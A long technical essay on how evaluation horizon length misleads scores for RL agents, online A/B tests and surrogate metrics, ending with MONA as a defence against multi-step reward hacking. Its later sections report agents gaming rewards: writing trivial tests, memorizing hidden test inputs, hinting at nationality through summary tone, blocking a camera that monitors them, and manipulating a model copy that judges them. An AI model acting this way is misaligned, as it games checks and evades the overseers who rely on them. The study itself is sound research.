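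Agents also break agreements before the end of a run. In the competition that Vending Times describes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

### How far the comparison with chaotic systems goes

A vending machine that an agent runs well is in some ways like a temporary state of a fluid flow. Sales continue normally for an unpredictable time and then collapse, and the agent rarely revives them. Backlund and Petersson found that sales lasted 102 days on average under Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only eight under Claude 3.5 Haiku. Five runs per model are too few to tell whether collapse comes at a constant rate, as it does for turbulence in a pipe.

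The coding experiments allow a similar estimate. Chen and colleagues counted how often each model got through a whole task without breaking a test that had previously passed. Most models did this in fewer than a quarter of tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did it in more than half. If every task lasted 20 rounds and the risk were constant, a model that did this in a quarter of tasks would have a 6.7% chance of breaking something in each round, and one that did it in half would have a 3.4% chance. The risk may not be constant, since 12 of the 20 models broke tests more often in later rounds. But if there were no real trend and the models were independent, 12 or more would show a rise by chance about one time in four.

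At least one benchmark, MerchantBench, has an exact counterpart to mixing time. The weight of each past order in the shop's rating shrinks by the same factor every day. The effect of a bad week on the rating therefore fades at a known rate, and a run much longer than this decay time would show most of the damage from careless selling.

For a codebase or a company as a whole, there is nothing similar to measure, because these systems have no long-run statistics to approach. A codebase grows, its users ask for new things, and it never returns to an earlier condition. The long-run average reward from the earlier sections is therefore undefined, so a score can't be divided into a lasting rate and a temporary gain. A calm flow also relapses into turbulence by itself because the physics has not changed, whereas bad code stays as it is until someone edits it.

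The effect of a company's start can grow over time instead of fading. If the business reinvests its profits, a lucky first month leaves more money to invest in the second. The human participants in MerchantBench started with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit, and ended with about 218,000. Demand in that simulation also follows one real calendar year, with a slump at the Spring Festival and peaks on the big shopping days, so the last month would differ from the first even if the agent did exactly the same things.

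Some ratios may still settle while the codebase keeps growing. Average erosion in the human projects was between 0.32 and 0.37 at every level of popularity, from hobby projects to major frameworks, which suggests a typical level for code that people maintain. The agents' erosion rose by 0.026 per stage from an average of 0.68. Erosion cannot exceed 1, so it could rise at that rate for only about 12 more stages. It must eventually level off or fall, but no problem in the benchmark was long enough to show where.

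## Field trials of online services whose gains fade

The simulated shop customers in the previous section react to bad service according to rules that a programmer wrote, but users of a real online service learn and change their habits, which can take weeks or months. Companies usually judge a change to the service much sooner, with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the current version (A) and others a new one (B). *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that a typical test lasts three days to three months, and cites a report on 13 organisations where most tests lasted two weeks or less.

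According to the workshop, a change to how social media posts are ranked takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only 15% of it has appeared after one week and 28% after two. A two-week test can therefore measure clicks well but miss most of the effect on whether people keep coming back.

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a trial in which a Microsoft application showed some users a page about new features the first time they opened it after an update. With about 300,000 users in each group, the effect on page views was already changing significantly in the first week, and by the end of the third week it was no longer detectable.

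### Learning to ignore ads

Google's search advertising is probably the best-documented case of an early gain that users gradually undo. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they measured it. Revenue from search ads is the product of six factors, which Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* quotes from the group's full paper:

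$$\text{revenue} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{task}} \times \frac{\text{ads}}{\text{query}} \times \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{ad}} \times \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{click}}.$$

Showing more ads per query raises revenue immediately if other factors stay the same. But users become more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they have already seen, including the pages those ads lead to. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) calls a decrease in this willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

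Users' willingness to click on ads is a stock that a service can deplete, like the fish in the earlier example. In an invented case, a service shows 10% more ads and clicks per ad eventually fall by 12%, which leaves revenue 3% lower. If clicks per ad decline exponentially, with 63% of the fall in the first 60 days, a two-week test shows a revenue gain of almost 9%. For about eight months, cumulative revenue stays above what the old ad load would have earned.

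Running the A/B test for longer was not enough to measure the learned change, which is often much smaller than the direct effect of showing different ads. The direct effect also drifts with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold's group found it practically impossible to correct for this drift with a model, so they changed the experiment. After the test, both groups receive version A for a while. Since both see the same thing during this post-period, any difference between them must come from what they saw before. The experimenters also make a similar comparison before the test to check that the groups started out alike.

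The drawback is that the result arrives only after the treatment ends, typically after about three months. To track the learning as it happened, the group added a second set of users who also received B, but drew this set afresh each day from a large pool that almost always received A. Both sets saw B on any given day, but only the permanent set had time to get used to it.

In ten tests of different ad loads and ranking methods, users' willingness to click moved towards a new steady level. Exponential curves with one common learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. With a common rate, a designer can estimate the final effect before the curve levels off. This method doesn't work for the turbulence controllers because their mixing time depends on the policy.

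Google used these methods to justify two large changes. In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which ads appear to give more weight to how satisfied users are after they click. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Google extended one step of this cut to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. Clicks per ad rose immediately because the remaining ads were better, then kept rising as users learned. By Gwern's reading of the graph, the increase eventually reached 18–20%.

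Hohnhold's group estimated that the cut would raise revenue in the long run, but the published figures are not enough to check this. Half as many ads with 18% more clicks each would give only 59% as many clicks. Gwern infers that people must have searched much more, perhaps 50–70% more. That inference is uncertain, because the 18% comes from one step and the halving from several, and the price per click may also have changed. The group found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to the search engine.

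A post-period, the time after a trial ends, measures what users have learned from a feature but not what the feature is worth while it stays in place. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) followed Spotify users after a trial of personalized podcast recommendations. The large effects on listening shrank quickly once the trial ended, and some disappeared. The recommendations had apparently not created a habit, but Spotify also briefly removed the row of suggested podcasts from its app, which gave users fewer chances to continue. The gain might have lasted if Spotify had kept the row.

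### Listeners who drift away

Google's users learned which ads to ignore, but users can also leave a service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, nine groups heard different numbers of ads, and the group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

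The effect of ads on Pandora listening grew for 12 to 15 months before it roughly levelled off. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% in the end, so a test of a month or two could have understated the harm by a factor of three. About 18% of the final loss came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether.

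Even so, the larger loss would not have reversed a decision based only on the number of ads played. The group with the most ads heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened 3% less in the final month, so it still heard roughly a third more ads in total. Ads also do not always harm users much. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) found in a nine-year experiment on Facebook that users' dislike of ads was either fairly small or offset by benefits such as discovering products.

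### How often the early result misleads

The specialists at the workshop thought that effects often change in size but rarely in sign, and that the published literature exaggerates reversals because they are more interesting. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft team that found no test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of them.

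The known exceptions mostly involve content quality, aggressive monetization in games, and pricing. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases in which companies changed the quality of what users saw.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group | Posts shown up by about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years |
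| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |

In the first two cases, worse service raised activity for a while. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* explains that people who get poor search results search more at first, which looks like growth, but more of them eventually leave. In the other two cases, a short test would have rejected a lasting improvement.

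The low rate of reversals is only partly reassuring. Two months is short compared with the 12 to 15 months that Pandora's listeners took to settle. Companies also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so the tests that run long are not a random sample. People proposed most of these changes, usually because they expected users to like them. An optimizer that searches for the highest early score might find harmful changes much more often, if making the service worse is an easy way to raise that score.

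### Predicting the long run from early measurements

Few companies can wait a year for every decision, so they try to predict the long run from early measurements. Hohnhold's group built a model that used early measures of ad quality to predict how willing users would eventually be to click. They had little data to fit it because each data point took a study of about three months. The effects of changes to page layout were much harder to predict.

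The surrogate index is a general method for this. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes *S* and background characteristics *X* into a prediction of a late outcome *Y*:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,].$$

They fit the prediction to historical data in which *Y* is already known. In a new experiment, they estimate the long-run effect as the difference in the average index between the two groups. In a job-training programme in California, employment over the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

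*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The treatment must be unrelated to people's other characteristics, which random assignment ensures. Early and late outcomes must be related in the same way in the historical data and the new experiment. The third assumption, called surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy:

$$Y \perp A \mid S, X.$$

Once we know a person's early outcomes and background, knowing whether they received the treatment *A* must not help predict *Y*. This means the treatment can affect *Y* only through the early outcomes.

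An optimizer can break this assumption by acting on the early outcomes directly. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends notifications every seven days. Suppose 40% of new users open an app on day 7, and 60% of those users are still active on day 60, compared with 20% of the others, so 36% of all new users are active on day 60. An optimizer that maximizes the index learns to send everyone a notification on day 7, which raises the share who open the app that day to 60%. The index now predicts that 44% will be active on day 60. But the extra visitors came only to clear the notification and are no more likely to stay than before, so the true figure is still 36%.

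Surrogacy fails here because a visit on day 7 predicts a different chance of staying for people who received a notification. Of the people who open the app that day, 47% stay if they received one, compared with 60% if they did not. The index has the same role as the value estimate in bootstrapping at a time limit, and both can be badly wrong when a policy reaches a familiar-looking state in a new way.

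If the notifications also drove some users away, the index would rise while retention (the share of users who keep coming back) fell. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this the surrogate paradox and points out that it can happen without any gaming, when something unmeasured affects both early and late behaviour. For example, people with more free time may use a service more now and also be more likely to stay. A model could then wrongly predict that pushing anyone to use the service more will make them stay.

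*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that researchers have often used early measurements as surrogates for the lasting effects of short treatments, such as job training. But these measurements cannot capture the whole effect of a permanent change, such as a new ad load or ranking method, because the change keeps affecting users after the measurements end.

The index can still be a good target for an optimizer. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested a policy that decides which customers to target. After the first month, estimates of the treatment's effect from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Training the policy directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. A policy trained on the index performed similarly to one trained on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson's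 group note that this comparison had little statistical power. A policy that only chooses whom to target has fewer ways to game the index than one that can choose when to send notifications.

### Recommenders trained to bring users back

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, trains its recommender on stand-ins for retention. To find them, the team studied people who were active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and following chains of related images predicted this change well. Light browsing across many topics also appeared to predict it, but no longer did after the team adjusted for how many images each person had seen.

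The team then rewarded the recommender for leading users to deeper sessions and to new interests. They also penalized images that users opened and left almost at once without doing anything useful next. Most of the home page tests lasted three to four weeks. In one, the reward for deeper sessions raised sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%.

The first version of the penalty applied to any image that a user left within one second. Overall results for the home page improved, but when the team measured for longer, retention and engagement trended down among less active users. The new ranking had also drawn activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The team reduced the limit to half a second for less active users and adjusted the weight of the penalty. In a month-long test of the new version, meaningful sessions rose by 0.16%, and the trends in daily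 and weekly users were positive for both groups.

This is the closest field case here to an episode horizon artifact in a learned policy, but the short window was only part of the problem. The overall average also hid what was happening to less active users, so running the test longer might not have revealed it if only that average was reported. Even a month may be too short to judge the corrected version, since the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about that long to reach half its final size.

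A second Pinterest trial ran for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that the company trained a recommender to favour images that people would save and come back to. Clicks on saved images rose by 0.95–1.42%, and the rise was larger when the team counted return visits over seven days instead of only on the same day.

These trials involve real users and money, and delays that no simulation designer chose, so they are good evidence that a short test can mislead the people who rely on it. They are much weaker evidence about whether a learning agent would discover and exploit a slow reaction by itself, because people made most of the important choices. Google's staff decided how many ads to show, and Pinterest's engineers chose the rewards, noticed the decline and corrected it.

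*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system on the Chinese video service Kuaishou. In late 2024 the company used it for 20% of users on its short-video feed for two months. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, gains the paper describes as large at that scale. The designers had built the system to pursue long-term value, so the trial could not show what a short-sighted agent would have done. To find out, a company would have to train one agent on days of user behaviour and another on months, then follow each agent's users for a year or more.

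## How to choose an evaluation horizon

Few designers can follow every policy for a year, so they need some way to decide how long a test is long enough. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Decide whether the real task ends, and when.
2. List the time scales of the system.
3. Discard the initial transient, unless it is part of the task.
4. Make the run long enough to keep the statistical error small.
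5. Compare the policies at several horizons and see whether their order changes.

If the task really ends, the right horizon is the task's own length, and the score should include both the start and the finish. For example, if a factory switches a pump on every morning and off every evening, the horizon is one working day. Discarding the first hour would leave out a cost that the owner pays every day.

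For a continuing task, the run must be much longer than the slowest process that affects the reward. In the turbulent channel described earlier, the Lyapunov time is about 48 wall time units and the initial transient lasts about 500. The time between calm intervals can be longer still. If it is 1,000 units, averaging over 30 intervals takes 30,000 units. Some slow processes come from outside the system, such as the yearly cycle of sales in a shop. A new controller can also slow a system down, so the designer should check for slow processes again after training.

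### Discarding the initial transient

*Analyzing methods of mitigating initialization bias in transportation simulation models* (Taylor, 2010) classifies Welch's method as graphical. The designer runs the same policy several times, averages the reward at each moment across the runs, smooths the result with a moving average, and judges by eye where the curve levels off.

The marginal standard error rule (MSER) does this with a formula. From a run of *n* rewards, it deletes the first *d*, choosing *d* to minimize

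$$\frac{1}{(n-d)^2}\sum_{i=d+1}^{n}\left(x_i-\bar x_d\right)^2,$$

where *x̄_d* is the average of the rewards that remain. Deleting untypical early rewards shrinks the sum, but deleting too many shrinks (*n* − *d*)² as well, so the minimum is a compromise. A common version, MSER-5, first averages the data in batches of five. Hoad (2010) tested it extensively while looking for a method that commercial simulation software could apply automatically.

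MSER would not have shown that the score of controller B from the first section is too high. B cuts drag by 10% for 400 time units and by 70% for the next 200. On that 600-unit record, MSER deletes the first 400 units as a transient and gives a lasting reduction of 70%. EXCELLERAT's *Removing the warm up period from the output* restricts the search to the first half of the run, in which case the rule deletes nothing and gives 30%. Both estimates are above the true figure of 10% because the atypical period comes at the end of the record, and warm-up removal corrects for an atypical start. EXCELLERAT adds that the method can work in reverse to find where a steady period ends, but the record must include that end.

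Choosing the warm-up length and computing the average from the same data can itself introduce bias. Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) recommend choosing the warm-up length from pilot runs, then computing the average from a separate long run.

Not everyone thinks this step is necessary. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which computes averages from a long random simulation, has the same start-up problem. In the introductory chapter of the *Handbook of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Geyer advises starting each run where the last one ended. He also points out that start-up bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* and random error only to 1/√*T*, so the bias is negligible in a long enough run.

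A run can need to be very long before its start-up bias is smaller than its random error. Suppose that the random error is 1/√*T* and that the run starts in a state with a bias of 70, like policy B's good state. The start-up bias is then about 70/*T*, which is larger than the random error until *T* = 4,900. Even at 10,000 steps it is 0.007, compared with a random error of 0.01. Starting where the last run ended helps less when the policy has changed, because a typical state under the old policy may not be typical under the new one.

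*Performing the Method of Replication-Deletion* gives a rule of thumb that a run should be ten times as long as the part deleted. For a channel with a 500-unit transient, that means 5,000 units, over eight times as long as the episodes Sonoda's group used. Practice varies widely. In *Implicit Velocity Correction Schemes for Scale-Resolving Simulations of Incompressible Flow* (2026), MSER estimated that the transient ended at about 7 time units. Most of the averages began at unit 30, which is very cautious, but they covered just 8 units.

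### How long the rest of the run should be

The random error of an average depends on how similar successive rewards are. The autocorrelation *A*(*k*) measures how closely rewards *k* steps apart move together, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all. Adding it up over all gaps gives the integrated autocorrelation time:

$$\tau = \tfrac12 + \sum_{k\ge 1} A(k).$$

Janke (2002), in *Statistical Analysis of Simulations*, derives the error of a time average from this. The variance of an average of *T* rewards is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of rewards, divided by *T*². If σ is the standard deviation of a single reward, pairing each reward with itself contributes σ²/*T*. Pairs that are *k* steps apart contribute about 2*A*(*k*)σ²/*T*, as long as *k* is much smaller than *T*. The total is

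$$\text{variance of the average} \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\tau}{T}.$$

The run is therefore worth about *T*/2τ independent measurements.

Suppose σ = 0.10, τ = 50 and the designer wants a standard error of 0.01. The variance of the average must then be 0.0001, so *T* = 2 × 0.01 × 50 / 0.0001 = 10,000 steps, which is equivalent to 100 independent measurements. A 600-step run would have a standard error of 0.04. Comparing two policies takes longer because both averages are uncertain. For a difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, each policy needs 20,000 steps.

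The required run length grows quickly with precision. The 200τ run in this example gives an error of a tenth of σ. For a precision of around 1%, *Phase Transitions in Disordered Systems* (2010) estimates a run of roughly 10,000τ.

Definitions of τ differ by a factor of two. *Multi-Grid Monte Carlo via XY Embedding I* describes the factor of ½ as purely conventional, and *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulations and their Statistical Analysis* uses 1 + 2Σ*A*(*k*), which is twice as large. Using the larger value in the formula above would lengthen the example run from 10,000 steps to 20,000.

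The designer also has to estimate τ. One method is to add up the measured autocorrelation, stopping before the long gaps, where it is mostly noise. Another is to divide the run into 20 or 30 windows and measure how much their averages vary. *On the convergence of statistics in simulations of stationary turbulent flows* (2021) describes this second method for turbulence simulations, which are usually much shorter than experiments and so have larger sampling errors. The windows must be much longer than τ. In one of Geyer's examples, windows of 50 steps gave less than a third of the correct variance, which would make the standard error look about half its true size.

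Some software sets the run length automatically. The tool behind *DrivAerML* (2024), a collection of simulated air flows around cars, monitors the transient and the accuracy of chosen averages as each simulation runs. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) works backwards from the latest data to find where the average stabilizes. *Simulation Run Length Control in the Presence of an Initial Transient* studies a procedure designed to produce a confidence interval of a chosen width. These methods all rely on the data collected so far, so an unusually quiet stretch could presumably make them stop too soon.

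### When the run misses a rare switch

Suppose the system in the example has a second regime. The policy earns 0.30 per step in one regime and 0.10 in the other, and each regime lasts 50,000 steps on average. Within either regime, σ is 0.10 and τ is 50, as before.

A pilot run of 5,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no switch. The designer would then estimate τ as 50 and plan a run of 10,000 steps, which would have an 82% chance of staying in one regime throughout. If it did, its average would be about 0.30 or 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. The true long-run average is 0.20, ten standard errors away. Because switches are so slow, an average accurate to 0.01 takes about 5 million steps, 500 times as many as planned.

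Geyer calls this pseudo-convergence, and warns that if every run so far has been much too short, the runs contain no information about how long a run needs to be. The problem can get worse quickly in larger systems. Janke explains that when a material can exist in two phases, as at its melting point, the time a simulation takes to switch between them grows exponentially with the area of the boundary between the phases.

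Geyer considers it worse than useless to check whether many runs from different starting states agree if none of them starts in the missing regime, because their agreement is then falsely reassuring. Geyer advises running a simulation at least overnight and, half seriously, leaving it running from the day a paper is submitted until the referees reply.

This warning applies to people who know only the system's output. An engineer usually knows more, and can choose to start some runs in laminar flow, some in ordinary turbulence and some in a calm spell. But each run needs its own warm-up, so splitting the same number of steps into many short runs discards more data. A 500-step warm-up takes up half of the data in twenty runs of 1,000 steps, but only 2.5% in one run of 20,000 steps. The best compromise is probably a few long runs started from different states.

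### Comparing several horizons

A horizon sweep scores the same policies over a range of horizons. It costs little extra, because one long run contains all the shorter ones. For the two drag controllers, doubling the horizon three times gives these reductions in drag:

| Horizon (time units) | A | B | B, second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 2,400 | 25% | 15% | 10% |
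| 4,800 | 25% | 12.5% | 10% |

The order changes between 600 and 1,200 units. B's excess over its lasting 10% halves each time the horizon doubles, as the identity from the second section predicts once a system has settled. When this halving appears, the average over the second half of the run estimates the lasting rate much better than the score over the whole run does.

A change in the agents' ranking can be noise, so the designer should compare it with the standard errors. A stable ranking does not rule out a switch that would appear only in runs longer than the longest one tested.

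The designer can also vary the horizon from run to run. A fixed horizon makes scores easy to compare, but an agent that can track time can time its actions for the last step, and a late calm spell can raise every score. A random horizon prevents this timing, but it corrects for the calm spell only if the range extends far enough. If the horizon is drawn uniformly from 500 to 700 units, controller B still wins, averaging 27% to A's 25%. If the range is 600 to 3,000 units, B averages 18% and loses.

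Another option is to end the run at each step with a fixed probability 1 − γ. The run then lasts long enough to collect a reward *k* steps away with probability γ^*k*, so the expected total reward equals the discounted total, and this method favours early reward just as discounting does.

A staged horizon starts short and gets longer. Scoring 50 policies for 600 steps and then the best five for 10,000 takes 80,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for running all 50 for 10,000 steps each. The short stage may eliminate a policy that starts badly and does well later, like the one Guastoni's group trained. Also letting through a few randomly chosen policies would show how often this happens.

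### The case against training over long horizons

Even if short windows mislead, training agents over longer episodes may not be best, because it takes more computation and makes it harder to learn which actions helped. With σ = 0.10 and τ = 50, the standard deviation of total reward is about 24 for a 600-step episode and 100 for a 10,000-step episode.

Suppose an action adds 1 to an episode's total reward. To measure that effect with a standard error of 1, a simple learner that tries the action once per episode needs about 600 episodes of 600 steps (360,000 steps in total) or 10,000 episodes of 10,000 steps (100 million). Practical methods need far fewer steps because they estimate future reward, but those estimates can be wrong.

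A longer horizon also gives the agent more opportunities for reward hacking. If the agent counts rewards over the whole episode instead of only the next one, it has a reason to set up a trick that raises its reward twenty steps later.

Evidence from coding agents is consistent with this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. But for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points among the worst cases. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

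This is weaker evidence about horizons than it looks, because the study varied task size rather than the agents' training horizon. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and less capable models had larger gaps, so some of the gap may be due to poor programming rather than gaming.

*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) describes a language model trained with small rewards along the way as well as one for the outcome. During training, its accumulated reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. Both rose with a different way of combining the rewards.

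### MONA: short optimization with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to train agents over a short horizon without making them short-sighted. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent chooses the action *a* in state *s* that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent gets no credit for rewards that actually arrive later. It therefore learns a long plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

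The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine several steps to earn an undeserved reward. It does not stop a single bad action from earning a high reward. Farquhar's group compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to make the tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests.

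In the second, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and scored higher than the finances alone would allow. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

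The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Farquhar's group varied the optimization horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at short horizons and blocked the camera more often at longer ones. With noisy approval, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

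The researchers designed these small tasks to make cheating possible. A fourth task, in which agents might have learned to collude in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion either. MONA can also prevent an agent from finding good plans that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing problems is usually enough.

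The only later test covered here, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), is small. Heath first checked the original group's released data, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a judgement learned from examples. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for about 1,500 steps instead of roughly a million, and most settings had only one run. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this is hardly evidence that learned approval is safe.

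### Training short and judging long

MONA's short horizon is compatible with a long evaluation, because a designer can choose the optimization horizon and the evaluation horizon separately.

In principle, optimizing over a short horizon need not make the agent perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues proved that optimizing one step at a time gives the best policy if the approval equals the true value of the future under that policy. Valuing each unit of remaining fish at 1.27 had much the same effect in the fishery example. If the approval is based on an expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

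A longer horizon can lead to a worse choice if it still leaves out later rewards. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path, which is the better one. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second and ends up with a total of −91 instead of 91.

Training on short episodes is therefore enough when the agent's estimate of the future is accurate at the end of its horizon, as it was for Hopper. It is not enough when a calm spell always outlasts the episode, because the agent then overvalues the calm. An overseer who doesn't know that the calm will end would make the same mistake when giving approval, and only a long evaluation can reveal it.

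But the long evaluation has to stay separate from training. Farquhar's group tried basing approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the summaries it wrote, and the hacking returned. Something similar could happen more slowly if a designer keeps choosing policies by their long-run scores. It seems safer to use the long runs mainly as a final check, with new starting states each time.

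How short the optimization horizon should be depends on the reward. A simulation can measure drag accurately, so the main drawbacks of a longer horizon are noise and extra computation. When the reward is a set of tests or a human rating, the agent can learn to game it, which makes the case for a short horizon much stronger.

| Kind of task | Horizon rule | Main way the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ends by itself, like a race | Score the whole task, including the start and finish | Someone later uses the policy in a task that continues |
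| Continues and settles quickly, like a walking robot | Discard the transient, then run for 2σ²τ divided by the square of the target error | A rare switch never appears, so the estimate of τ is far too low |
| Has long-lived temporary states, like turbulence | Do a few long runs from different regimes and compare several horizons | The temporary state outlasts every run |
| Can run down a store, like a battery | Cover several cycles of the slowest store and put a value on what is left | The value is wrong |
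| Involves people who adapt, like advertising | Continue until the effect levels off, often for months | Other conditions change in the meantime |
| Never settles, like a growing codebase | Match the horizon to the decision and repeat from several starting points | The main costs arrive after the horizon |
| Has a reward that is easy to game | Optimize over a few steps with far-sighted approval, and judge with long, separate tests | The approval depends on outcomes, or is too poor to teach the task |

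## How to detect a gain that will not last

The most direct test is to keep the same policy running after scoring stops. Within a few more time units, drag controller B's reduction would fall from 70% to 10%. If the agent can see how much time is left, the designer should also repeat the whole run with a longer announced limit. An agent that saves a burst for the end will move it to the new end. If the clock runs past zero, the agent may behave badly only because it never saw such inputs in training.

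A plot of reward against time would have raised suspicion about B even earlier, because B's whole lead over controller A comes from the last third of the episode. But a late rise can also be the start of a lasting improvement, as when a flow becomes laminar. The runs should be plotted separately, because if 25 flows relapse suddenly at random times, their average declines smoothly, even though none of them deteriorated slowly.

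Other tests change one thing about the run, and each has a blind spot.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continue past the limit | A relapse soon after scoring stops | A later relapse |
| Run without control from the same starting states | Calm spells that would have happened anyway | A temporary calm that the agent really does cause |
| Switch the controller off at the end | Whether the final state sustains itself | A lasting gain that needs constant control |
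| Disturb the final state | A fragile state that a noise-free simulation preserves | Disturbances of a kind nobody tried |
| Use new starting states | Luck, or a trick that works from only one start | A trick that works from every start |
| Use a larger system | A calm that needs a small domain | A slow relapse of the whole system |

Even a few uncontrolled runs are useful. If an uncontrolled flow has a calm spell during the scoring period one time in ten, a single calm run under control is weak evidence that the controller works, but three calm runs out of three would happen by chance only once in a thousand.

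The control-off test is easy to misread because most good controllers would fail it, although the double-streak flow of Linot's group passed. A heater that keeps a room warm does not rely on a temporary state, yet the room cools when someone turns it off. The designer should save the final state and start at least two runs from it, one with control and one without. A gain that disappears in both runs was temporary, while one that disappears only without control lasts as long as the controller runs.

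### Runs that end before any relapse

The extended runs often also end with the system still in its favourable state. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can use such runs to set an upper limit on the relapse rate.

Suppose a designer observes 25 independent runs for 900 time units each in the favourable state and sees no relapse. If relapses happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of this result is

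$$P(\text{no relapse}) = e^{-25 \times 900\,\lambda} = e^{-22{,}500\,\lambda}.$$

The probability of seeing no relapse in 22,500 units falls to 5% when the relapse rate λ is ln 20 / 22,500, or about 0.00013 per unit. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one relapse would be above 95%. So at 95% confidence, the rate is below this value and the mean duration is above about 7,500 units, which may still be too short. Showing in the same way that a state lasts at least 100,000 units on average would take about 300,000 units without a relapse.

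Only time in the favourable state counts towards the total. If each of the 25 flows took 300 of its 900 units to become calm, the total is 15,000 units and the limit on the mean duration drops to 5,000. The runs must also be independent, because 25 copies of one deterministic run would give a limit of only 300.

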